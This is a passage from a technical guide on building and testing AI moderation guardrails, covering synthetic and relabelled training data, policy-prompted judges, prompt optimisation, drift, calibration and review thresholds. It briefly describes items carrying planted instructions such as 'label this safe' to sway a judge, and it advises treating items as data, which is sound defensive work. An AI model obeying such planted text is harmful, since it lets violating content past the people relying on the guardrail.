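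Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to retrain and retest LionGuard 2 if OpenAI changed its embedding model, and that it is weaker in Tamil than in its other languages. They also report that the safe/unsafe head contradicts the category heads on nearly 5% of test items. In most of these cases it flags a text that no category head flags, and they conclude that no harmful text escapes. That conclusion is too strong, because the safe/unsafe head passed a text that a category head flagged on 0.7% of items, or about 300 of 43,075, and both kinds of head can miss the same violation. They recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

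### Stretching a few human judgements with synthetic data

A new policy may come with only a few examples. LLMs can write more. LionGuard 2's developers used them to turn forum comments into chatbot requests. One comment, "your advice is garbage", became a question about how to scold a colleague for his trash advice. Rewriting can change whether a text violates the policy, so the developers had their three LLMs label the new versions too.

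Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generate an entire training set this way. They need only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. Their method has five steps:

1. An LLM lists the ways in which cases under the policy can vary, such as how a user might rephrase a question, and several possibilities for each.
2. The software picks one possibility and a target label at random, so the labels start out balanced.
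3. The LLM writes a borderline example to fit, with a reason for its label.
4. One copy of the LLM, the "advocate", defends the label and never changes its position. Two others act as judges. They have up to two rounds to agree with the label.
5. If they don't, the LLM revises the example in response to their objections and tries again. After a set number of failures, the software discards the example.

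Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini to write and judge 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks: detecting when a customer repeats a message too often, when a bot reveals an employee's location, when an AI agent's plan breaks its instructions, and when a text gives health advice. The table shows accuracy on the 112 to 200 test items per task that people had labelled or written.

| Model | Repetition | Location | Plan | Health advice |
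|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, before fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with the policy | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The fine-tuned model was much better than its original version on every task. It was clearly ahead of GPT-5-mini only on health advice. Its lead was only about three items on repetition and two on plans, and the two models tied on location. Matching GPT-5-mini with a much smaller model is still useful for a guardrail that has to check every message.

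The debate seems to improve accuracy a lot. In a separate test, accuracy was 0.85 with the debate, 0.58 when the researchers trained on unchecked examples, and 0.53 when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. The researchers suggest that a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgement.

However, a debate between LLMs cannot decide what the policy should mean. In one example, a customer asked whether adding "legs", or separate bets, to a combined bet would increase the payout, then whether it would decrease it. One judge thought these opposite questions counted as repetition. The example passed after the generator deleted one of the questions. The example was cleaner, but it was still unclear under the policy whether opposite questions count as repetition. A team could save such disputes for the people who write the policy.

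Mazza and Levi used people mainly for testing. Annotators added cases to the human test sets and verified every item in separate synthetic test sets. The synthetic tests were often easier than the human ones. On health advice, the fine-tuned model scored 0.99 on the synthetic set but 0.89 on the human set, so a team that tested only on synthetic items would have expected about 1 error per 100 items instead of 11.

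People should also check a random sample of synthetic training labels. If they read 200 and find 10 wrong, the error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. They can then look for a pattern in the 10 errors, which may point to a vague rule or a fault in the generator's instructions.

### Labels inherited from another policy

Public datasets offer thousands of free labels, but each label reflects someone else's policy. Under Meta's policy for Llama Guard, for example, even a supportive reply to someone who mentions harming themselves is unsafe unless it links to health resources. A counselling service might well accept a supportive reply without a link.

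Labels can go out of date within one organisation too. The first LionGuard policy classed hatred based on sexual orientation as "hateful", but the second classes derogatory language about sexuality as "insults" because its list of protected traits does not include sexuality. The second team reused many of the forum comments but relabelled them.

Labels can pass through several projects. For 1,888 real user prompts in WildGuard's data, Rao and colleagues took the labels from OpenAI's moderation tool. Zaratiana and colleagues then trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's data, so some of GLiGuard's verdicts may reflect a policy that OpenAI wrote for a different product.

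*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which combines nine safety datasets, warns that translating their categories directly into a common list introduces errors. Instead, three models relabeled the items. A label was accepted only if all three agreed, and disputed conversations went to human annotators along with definitions and examples. *Protect* (2025) reports that one model changed about 21% of the labels its developers had inherited, mostly by marking "failed" items as acceptable. These changes were not necessarily correct, so the figure measures only how often the model disagreed with the inherited labels.

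The largest of these efforts is DT-Guard, from Ant Group. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, started with 1,918,565 labelled samples and had the language model GLM-5.1 label them again. What happened next depended on whether the labels matched:

- If the new label matched the old one, they kept the sample.
- If it didn't, GLM-5.1 judged the sample three more times. When all three verdicts agreed on a change, experts checked it. They kept the corrections they confirmed and removed the rest.
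- If the three verdicts were split, they relabelled the sample "borderline".

This left 1,121,574 samples, or 58.46%. The researchers then balanced the categories, which reduced the total to 811,897.

Expert checks are useful, but they cover only the cases where the model is consistent and disagrees with the old label. If GLM-5.1 repeats an old mistake, nobody sees it. Experts also don't see the split verdicts, which are the cases that *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* sends to people. Having experts check a small random sample from every group would show where the remaining errors are. Under the rules as described, experts would have had to reject nearly 800,000 samples, so there was probably some other filtering.

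DT-Guard's average F1 was 0.886 on prompts and 0.870 on responses, compared with 0.852 and 0.863 for Qwen3Guard, a model twice its size. Liu and colleagues did not train a version on the original labels, so their results cannot show how much the voting and expert checks contributed. Much of the gain came from later training on difficult cases.

### One label for two messages

The first Aegis dataset has one label for each whole dialogue, so an output filter trained on it could learn to block refusals. Suppose 500 dialogues contain dangerous requests, and the bot refuses in 300 of them. If the labels mark all 500 dialogues as unsafe, they are wrong for the bot's 300 refusals.

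A team must relabel the responses before using such data. For the second Aegis dataset, Ghosh and colleagues combined human annotations with a "jury" of several LLMs that judged whether responses were safe.

### Training data with too many violations

Teams usually train on a much higher proportion of violations than real traffic contains, because a classifier can learn little from a few examples. About 39% of DT-Guard's training samples were unsafe, and another 5.5% were borderline. A classifier trained on such a mix may give scores that are too high in live use.

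Suppose 40% of the training items violate the policy, but only 1% of live messages do. On data with the training mix, 80% of items that score 0.8 are violations, so the odds are 4 to 1. If only the proportions change, the odds for live messages with that score are:

4 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.60) = 0.061

That is a probability of about 5.7%. With LionGuard 2's mix of 13% unsafe texts, the same calculation gives 21%. In either case, a moderator who read "0.8" as an 80% chance of a violation would greatly overestimate it. The classifier may still rank messages well, so the team can keep the balanced training data, but the team should choose the threshold using labelled messages in their real proportions.

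## Putting reviewers' judgements into a policy prompt

A team with a written policy but few labels can skip training and have a language model judge each item against the policy. The team still needs some labels, though far fewer than training requires. It puts a handful in the prompt as examples, uses a larger group to find the wording that works best, and tests the finished judge on the rest.

### How the judge reads a policy

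OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a policy-prompted judge that anyone can download. It handles only text and comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI was still supporting it in March 2026, when its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offered ready-made policies written as prompts for the model.

The application sends the policy as the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the item as the user's message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another, in the format the policy specifies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a trained classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. OpenAI also used human labels to train Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching experts'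 verdicts.

The written reasoning can help a reviewer find a rule that the judge has misread, but it doesn't prove that the judge followed the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy.

A judge may also rely on its general idea of harm. *LPG* tested this by deleting the rule that an unsafe item violated and keeping the others, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. A team can run the same test on its own prompt. If the judge still flags an embassy referral after the team deletes the embassy rule, it is probably reacting to something other than that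 rule.

The item can also mislead the judge, because its writer may add an instruction such as "label this safe". In one test, OpenAI checked whether user messages could make the model say a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates may differ for moderation. A team should still tell the judge to treat the item as data, and should test it on some items that contain planted instructions.

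### Laying out the prompt

OpenAI's user guide recommends four parts. The right-hand column below adapts the embassy rule from earlier and is only an illustration.

| Part | Purpose | Illustrative text |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Say what to judge and how to answer | Judge only the assistant's answer. Return 1 if it violates the policy, 0 if it does not, or R if a reviewer must decide. |
| Definitions | Explain key terms | "Directing" means telling the user to contact an office, or giving its contact details. |
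| Criteria | Separate violating from acceptable content | 1: directs a user who fears their home government to its embassy. 0: warns the user against contact, or refers them to another country's embassy. R: the user mentions asylum but not whom they fear. |
| Examples | Show 4–6 short cases close to the line | User fled arrest at home. "Your embassy can replace the passport; here is its address": 1. Same user. "Speak to a refugee lawyer before contacting your embassy": 0. |

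The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when a rule applies. It also recommends stating which policy takes precedence when two conflict, and repeating the output format just before the examples. Reviewers' labels are most useful for choosing the examples. Good examples are cases that reviewers first disagreed about and then agreed on, especially if a similar case got the opposite label.

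OpenAI suggests 400–600 tokens for the whole policy, or roughly 300–450 English words. Six examples of 40 tokens each would take up 240 of those, leaving little room for longer ones. The suggested range is based only on "early testing", and the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. The shorter range is a sensible starting point, but a team should test a longer policy if its rules need more explanation.

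The output can be a single digit, a category or a verdict with a short reason. According to OpenAI, asking for a reason makes the model consider the rules more carefully. It also helps to ask for a rule number, so the team can count errors by rule.

Putting several policies into one prompt saves calls but lowers accuracy somewhat. OpenAI found "small but meaningful" losses as it added policies. In its internal test of several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, but an item counted as right only if the verdict matched the experts' labels on every policy. Accuracy on each policy could therefore be much higher. If errors were independent, a judge that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score 47%, and one that was right 93% of the time on each of ten would score 48%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy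 on a single policy.

The figure is more useful for comparing models. The general model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. On ToxicChat, with one short policy, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 79.3%.

*SafePyramid* (2026), a test of guardrails on complicated policies, found that gpt-oss-safeguard performed much better when it judged one rule at a time than when it worked through the full policy. But checking ten rules in separate calls costs much more than checking them all in one. A compromise is to give the most serious rules their own calls and group the others.

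### Keeping the labels apart

A team with 500 labelled items might put 6 in the prompt, use 250 to improve the wording and keep 244 for the test. An item in the prompt cannot test the judge, because the prompt includes the answer. The 250 items can't give a fair score either, because if the team tries 20 wordings on them and keeps the best, that wording's score is partly luck.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, correct for this luck when they choose a prompt. Their simpler method works as follows:

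1. A program writes a pool of prompts, using only the first set of labels.
2. Each prompt judges a second set. The software counts the attacks it misses and calculates an upper confidence bound on its true miss rate.
3. The software rejects every prompt whose bound exceeds the team's limit.
4. Of the remaining prompts, it picks the one that lets the most harmless items through. If none remain, it picks nothing.
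5. A third set tests the chosen prompt.

The bound on a prompt's miss rate has to be looser when the team chooses from more prompts. If a single prompt misses none of 300 attacks, the team can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 1.0%. If the team picked that prompt from a pool of 20, the bound is 2.0%. A bigger pool may contain a better prompt, but the team needs more labelled attacks to show that it is better.

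The selected prompts stayed within the chosen miss rate in held-out tests on four datasets, which covered attacks such as attempts to override a model's instructions. The guarantee depends on live attacks resembling the labelled ones, so it could fail as soon as a new kind of attack appears.

### Improving the prompt automatically

A person can improve a prompt by reading the judge's errors and rewriting the unclear parts, and software can repeat this process many times if it has labels to score each attempt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods.

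The simplest approach changes only the examples in the prompt. With 60 labelled items and room for 6, there are about 50 million possible sets, too many to try them all. One search method, simulated annealing, starts with a set and adds, removes or swaps one example at a time. It usually keeps changes that raise the score, but early on it sometimes accepts a worse set so that it doesn't stop at one that no single change can improve. Another method builds a statistical model of which sets have scored well and uses it to choose the next set to try.

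Rewriting the rubric, the part of the prompt that defines each score, takes more work from a language model:

1. A strong model reads the current rubric and a limited number of labelled cases.
2. It writes six new rubrics from scratch and six revisions of the current one.
3. The judge scores the same small batch of labelled items with each of the twelve, and with the original.
4. The software keeps whichever of the thirteen agrees best with the labels.

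GEPA, a reflective search method, revises a population of prompts over many rounds. A language model reads a record of how the judge handled some cases, works out what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt. The software tests each revision on a small batch of cases, then tests the promising ones more fully.

GEPA also keeps prompts that do well on particular kinds of cases, even if their average is lower. Suppose prompt A gets 9 of 10 embassy cases and 5 of 10 medical cases right, B gets 5 and 9, and C gets 8 and 7. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average would keep C and discard A and B. GEPA can keep all three because no prompt outscores another on both kinds of cases. A later revision may then build on A's handling of embassy cases or B's handling of medical cases.

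Even the simplest of these methods can appear to help. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a judge for ChatInvent, an assistant that AstraZeneca's chemists use to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts scored 30 of ChatInvent's answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and staying within scope. The researchers gave 20 of these to an optimiser, which kept eight as examples in the judge's prompt. On the other ten, the judge's agreement with the experts' majority rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

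That gain is smaller than it looks. An exact match counted as 1, a difference of one step as 0.5 and two steps as 0. Ten answers with four scores each make 40 comparisons, so the total rose from 32 to 34.5, equivalent to removing five one-step disagreements. The researchers had also used the ten test answers in choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro over three other judges. The result is encouraging, but a repeat with another ten answers could easily show no gain.

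Some of the disagreement came from the experts themselves. One marked only one of the 30 answers as falling short on scope, while another marked 13. Adding examples chosen by majority vote may teach the judge to side with the more lenient experts, but whoever writes the policy still has to decide what "scope" should mean.

### Soft prompts

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adds lists at the start that don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts only those lists, leaving the model unchanged. With 32 added lists of 4,096 numbers each, for example, training would change 131,072 numbers.

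*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) tested soft prompts on FairBotBench, a collection of online shopping conversations. Three people had rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The study used 9,615 English replies for training and 1,941 for testing, and trained a separate soft prompt for each rating on each of four open models.

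In all 12 combinations, models agreed more closely with the human ratings when given the soft prompt than when given only a short written rubric. With the soft prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B, a fairly small model, beat both GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three ratings when the GPT models had only the short rubric. The published scores are slightly inflated because the researchers trained two versions of each soft prompt and reported whichever did better on the test set.

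Much of the improvement may come from correcting a judge whose ratings were very inaccurate. With the short rubric, Qwen's alpha for toxicity was −0.398, which is worse than chance. It put most replies at the toxic end of the scale, while people had mostly rated them 4 or 5, meaning polite or nearly so. When the researchers gave Qwen the full guidelines written for the human annotators, alpha rose to 0.757 without any training. The full guidelines improved toxicity ratings for all four models, but had mixed effects on bias and personalisation. Giving the judge the reviewers' own instructions takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible first step.

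The toxicity soft prompts also helped on ToxiGen, a different dataset of short texts, but the best alpha there was 0.619. Nobody can read a soft prompt to check which rule it applies, and a team needs access to the model's internals to train one. Janusko and colleagues advise treating each soft prompt as specific to its model, and they did not test whether a prompt trained for one model works on another. Nearly 10,000 labels would also be enough to train an ordinary classifier, but the study doesn't compare one with the soft prompts.

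### Judge drift

A judge that passes its test can become less accurate later, even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. For example, customers may start asking about different things, or the team may revise its policy. *PromptOps* treats improving the prompt as regular maintenance and tests how well that works.

The researchers took 600 German–English conversations from FairBotBench and drew streams of 500 chatbot turns from them. After each turn, the judge received the average of the three human ratings. Error was the average distance between the judge's score and this human average. The baseline was a static prompt that another model had generated from a description of the criteria.

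The software updated the other prompts after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214 to simulate drift. The table gives median results for the judge based on GPT-5.4-nano, on streams where low scores came first. The percentages compare each method's error with that of the static prompt.

| Turns | Error with medium rubric rewriting | Medium rubric rewriting against static prompt | GEPA plus example selection against static prompt |
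|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.37 | 58.0% better | 50.6% better |
| 215–265, just after it | 0.66 | 12.1% worse | 20.5% better |
| 266–417, after the next update | 0.69 | 10.8% better | 25.9% better |
| 418–500, after the last update | 0.52 | 24.9% better | 27.0% better |

Rubric rewriting ended up ahead of the static prompt, but its error never returned to the level before the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rewritten rubrics had become too specialised for the earlier scores, but did not prove it. Part of the swing also comes from the baseline, because the new scores happened to suit the static prompt better. Its error, calculated from the published percentages, seems to have fallen from between 0.8 and 0.9 to about 0.6 after the shift.

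The way the software chose its data may also have slowed the recovery. By default, each update used the turns since the last update for learning and the turns before that for comparing candidate prompts. At turn 265, half of the learning data and the entire comparison set (turns 96–163) came from before the shift, so the software was choosing a prompt for the old traffic. A team that knows when its traffic or policy changed should keep older items out of both sets, or at least score them separately.

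No method was best in every setting. With Gemma 4 as the judge, SIMBA, which adds rules and examples step by step, had the lowest error overall. Choosing examples alone gave steadier results with Gemma, with an advantage over the static prompt of 39.7% before the shift and 39.5% just after it. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. In an earlier comparison without a shift, one Gemma setup used 26.3 million tokens and did no better than another that used 18.7 million.

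Updating in response to errors worked better than updating on a fixed timetable. The most responsive setting started an update when the average error over the last 20 rated turns reached 0.4. Over the whole stream, this reduced the error of rubric rewriting from 0.53 to 0.47. GEPA's error fell to 0.49, from a timetable figure that the paper gives as both 0.55 and 0.59.

These tests make maintenance look easier than it would be in practice, because the feedback was immediate and clean. Three people had rated every turn, for a total of 1,500 ratings per stream. If a live team labels one message in 100, it needs 2,000 messages to fill a window of 20, and the labels may arrive days later. Users' complaints would be noisier still. The study also used only one dataset and three repetitions per condition, as its researchers acknowledge.

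Pinterest's system for measuring harmful posts has a simpler safeguard. According to Dobi and colleagues, a model and its prompt must pass a test on expert-labelled items before launch, and the company later repeats the test with fresh items to check for drift. Teams without enough feedback for automatic updates can still run these tests, and should also run one whenever the provider changes the model.

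### Correcting one rule without breaking the others

Because all the rules in a prompt are read together, editing one can change how the judge applies another. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor wording changes can alter decisions on unchanged content. It proposes replacing the judge with a collection of labelled precedents. A new item is decided by a vote using the labels of sufficiently similar precedents, and when the policy changes, the team relabels the affected ones. This avoids the wording problem, but the decisions then depend on finding the right precedents, which is hard when opposite answers share most of their words.

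Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, separate the rules instead. Their system checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's policies. A language model answers narrow true-or-false questions about the contract, and ordinary logic combines the answers into a verdict. An embassy rule built this way might ask three questions:

- Does the user fear their home government?
- Does the answer direct the user to an embassy?
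- Does that embassy belong to the government the user fears?

The guardrail would flag the answer only if all three were true. An expert who sees a wrong verdict could then check which of the three caused it.

Malik and colleagues describe three cases in which experts did this. In the first, one question was whether the contract required people to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure". The policy had no such time limit, so the experts removed those words and left the rule unchanged. In the second, the model had answered every question correctly, but the logic combined the answers too broadly. The experts simplified the logic and checked it on several kinds of clause. In the third, the rule had worked as intended, but the flagged clause needed no action in that contract. The experts recorded an exception instead of changing the rule, because a narrower rule might have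 missed a real problem in a later contract.

The principle of making the narrowest correction that fixes the error also applies to ordinary policy prompts. A reviewer should first decide whether the judge misread the item, the rule is wrong, or the case is a one-off.

On 475 decisions about five contracts, *PolicyGuard* had an F1 of 73.7%, compared with 42.9% for the best ordinary prompt. Its verdicts were also more consistent across repeated runs. *PolicyGuard* was right 93.4% of the time on a single run and right on all ten runs for 92.1% of decisions, while the figures for a plain prompt were 76.1% and 69.1%. However, all the policies came from one company, and a conversation is often harder to break into true-or-false facts than a contract clause.

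*PolicyGuard* tests each rule separately and doesn't describe a fixed regression set, a collection of labelled cases that the team reruns after every edit. A team should add one. Suppose it has 400 cases and the judge gets 340 right. An edit fixes 18 of the 60 errors but breaks 11 verdicts that were right. Accuracy rises by (18 − 11) ÷ 400, or 1.75 percentage points, but if the 11 new errors are all missed embassy referrals, the team should reject the edit or narrow it.

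Because verdicts can vary between identical runs, the team should run the old and new prompts several times before attributing a changed verdict to the edit. The regression set should include acceptable cases as well as violations, with a few for every rule. It can't also serve as the held-out set, because the team will adjust the prompt until these cases pass.

Badhe and Tiwari (2026) automate this accounting in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*. Their system, LEDGER, keeps the official policy text fixed and learns a separate list of detailed rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples. Each rule says when it applies and when it doesn't. The judge checks exceptions before violations and names the rule behind each verdict, so LEDGER can count how many errors each rule fixed and how many correct verdicts it made wrong. LEDGER then keeps reliable rules, revises harmful ones and removes those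 the judge never uses.

On three public datasets covering hate speech, social bias and unfair contract terms, LEDGER raised the average F1 across categories by 4.2 to 11.1 points compared with using the policy alone. It also reduced false positives on posts about particular groups by up to 24.1 percentage points. The bookkeeping is the useful part for a small team, since it needs only a spreadsheet and a judge that gives rule numbers.

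### Choosing between a prompt and a trained classifier

| | Policy-prompted judge | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to build it | 4–6 examples, and perhaps a few hundred labels to improve the wording | Usually thousands |
| Changing a rule | Edit the text and rerun the tests | Relabel the affected items, retrain and rerun the tests |
| Cost per item | Higher, because a large model reads the policy every time and may write out its reasoning | Lower, especially for a small network |
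| Accuracy | Can be good with few labels | Often better on a stable task with plenty of good labels |

Both need equally large held-out sets, because starting a judge with six examples doesn't make recall on rare violations easier to measure.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on "tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples" can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its user guide mentions only thousands of samples, and neither document gives a threshold for when training becomes worthwhile. That threshold probably varies a lot. In Mazza and Levi's tests, small models trained on 1,000 synthetic examples per task matched or beat a prompted GPT-5-mini.

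The computing a judge needs grows with traffic. For every million messages, a 500-token policy adds 500 million tokens for the judge to read on top of the messages themselves, although storing the processed policy can reduce the work. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

Some newer designs are meant to keep the policy editable without the delay. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) picks the relevant policy from a tree of policies and then classifies the item under that policy. In tests on AI agents, its separate check on permissions averaged 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 for a fine-tuned LLM judge. *AdaGuard* is meant to do the same, but its developers have not fully tested it with badly written policies.

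A judge is usually the better first choice for a new application, when the policy changes every week and few labels exist. Reviewers can check a sample of its verdicts and store their own decisions. Once the policy has settled, the team can train a classifier on those decisions and compare it with the judge on the same held-out set. The judge's unchecked verdicts shouldn't be the only training labels, because the classifier would learn the judge's mistakes.

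The two also work well together. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they select. These classifiers should have high recall, even if they flag many harmless items.

Suppose an application receives a million messages, of which 1,000 violate the policy. The classifier passes 98% of the violations and 5% of the acceptable messages to the judge, which is 980 + 49,950 = 50,930 messages, or about 5% of the traffic. If the judge catches 90% of the violations it receives, the system finds 882 of the 1,000, 18 fewer than the 900 the judge would catch if it checked every message.

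Screening can also reduce false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages, it makes about 500 such errors after screening, compared with nearly 10,000 if it checks every message. The real number would probably be higher than 500, because the acceptable messages that reach the judge are the ones that look most like violations.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if it finds a problem. That suits cases where seeing a bad answer for a few seconds does little harm. It would be a poor way to check an embassy's address, because a frightened user could copy the address down before the judge had finished.

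## Setting thresholds and testing the guardrail against human labels

Trained classifiers produce scores, and many judges can too if the team reads the probability they assign to the word "unsafe". The team then has to choose which scores should block an answer and measure how well the guardrail works at that threshold. As with choosing a prompt, the team needs one set of labels to choose the threshold and another to test it.

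### What a score of 0.8 means

A guardrail is well calibrated if its scores match how often reviewers find violations. For example, reviewers should mark about 80% of the items that score about 0.8 as violating. To check this, a team sorts labelled items into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that reviewers marked as violating. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items.

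| Score | Items | Average score | Share reviewers marked violating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 | 800 | 0.04 | 3% | 1 point |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 30% | 20 points |
| Over 0.8 | 100 | 0.93 | 60% | 33 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary, is the average gap weighted by each band's share of the items. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 33, or 6.1 points. The average is this low because the 800 easy items outweigh the 100 with the highest confidence, where the guardrail is badly overconfident. A team should look at the bands near its threshold as well as the average.

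Studies of guard models usually measure the model's confidence in whichever verdict it gave, safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this for nine models on 12 public datasets. Models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard's verdicts were accurate, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%.

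Newer models are still poorly calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on seven datasets and found average expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 8.8% to 25.8%. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. ECE also varied a lot by dataset. Qwen3Guard 8B's was 3.2% on one set of responses and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation data, so a published figure is a poor guide to calibration on a team's own traffic.

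Some differences in F1 may come from the threshold alone, as with the Aegis models. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than LLaDA-Guard (89.8 against 84.5, out of 100), but a lower F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 (68.9 against 77.6).

Temperature scaling, a simple repair, converts each score to log-odds, divides by a number called the temperature, and converts the result back. A temperature of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81, leaves 0.5 where it was, and doesn't change the order of the items. Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others, with modest results. The original Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes a more flexible repair, isotonic regression, which replaces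 each score with a value fitted to the accuracy observed at that level of confidence. Both methods work best with labels from the team's own application.

Neither helps much if a guardrail gives nearly every item a score of 0 or 1, as judges that write out their reasoning tend to do. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a Llama model as a safety classifier and tested it with and without reasoning. At the default threshold, the model was more accurate with reasoning, catching 76.9% of violations but also flagging 15.3% of safe items. With the threshold raised so that it flagged only 1% of safe items, it caught 13.8% of violations with reasoning and 40.0% without.

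This seems to happen because reasoning makes the model more confident in its wrong verdicts as well as its correct ones. In one example, a Llama model gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same pattern in a guard model for text and images. Reasoning put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. A team that needs very few false alarms should therefore test its judge with reasoning switched off. Asking the judge to state its confidence in words is a poor substitute for reading the probabilities. On several of the datasets that Chegini and colleagues used, a judge scored by its stated confidence caught no violations at a 1% false positive rate.

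### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose an item has probability *p* of violating the policy. Allowing it costs C_fn, the cost of a missed violation (a false negative), if it does violate. Blocking it costs C_fp, the cost of a wrong block (a false positive), if it doesn't. The expected costs are:

allow: p × C_fn

block: (1 − p) × C_fp

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fp is less than p × C_fn, which rearranges to:

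p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Few teams can put a number on the harm of a deportation, but they only need to decide how many times worse a missed embassy referral is than a needlessly blocked answer. Every threshold implies such a ratio, and leaving the threshold at 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. The ratio can differ by category. At 99 to 1, the team would block answers that score above 0.01 for embassy referrals, while the threshold for unsolicited adverts might stay at 0.5.

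The formula assumes that scores are real probabilities. If they aren't, the team can take a labelled tuning set in realistic proportions, try every threshold, and add up the errors at each one, weighted by how serious they are. The threshold with the lowest total is right for that guardrail even if a score of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A third option is to hold the item for a reviewer. This example assigns a penalty of 10 points to a wrong block, 90 to a missed violation and 2 to a review, including the harm done by the delay. It also assumes that the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers make mistakes.

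| Probability of a violation | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cost of blocking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 2 | 9.9 | Allow |
| 0.10 | 9 | 2 | 9 | Review |
| 0.50 | 45 | 2 | 5 | Review |
| 0.90 | 81 | 2 | 1 | Block |

Let C_r be the penalty for a human review, C_fn the penalty for allowing an item that should be blocked, and C_fp the penalty for blocking one that should be allowed. The guardrail should allow an item if the probability that it should be blocked is below C_r ÷ C_fn, and block it if that probability is above 1 − C_r ÷ C_fp. Items between those limits, here 0.022 and 0.8, go to human review. This range shrinks as C_r rises and disappears when C_r reaches 9 points.

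If more items fall in this range than people can read, the team should prioritize those where review saves the most points, which are not always those closest to 0.5. Reviewing an item at 0.5 saves 3 points compared with blocking it, the best automatic decision. At 0.1, review saves 7 points because blocking and allowing both have high expected losses there.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model to decide when a person should review an LLM's answer. The LLM labels each item "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The linear model then estimates the chance that this label is right, using the probabilities the LLM gave to the possible answers, the LLM's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. If the estimate is too low, the item goes to a reviewer. A label of "inconclusive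 evidence" also suggests that the reviewer should be a senior one, and "inconclusive definition" suggests that the policy needs to change.

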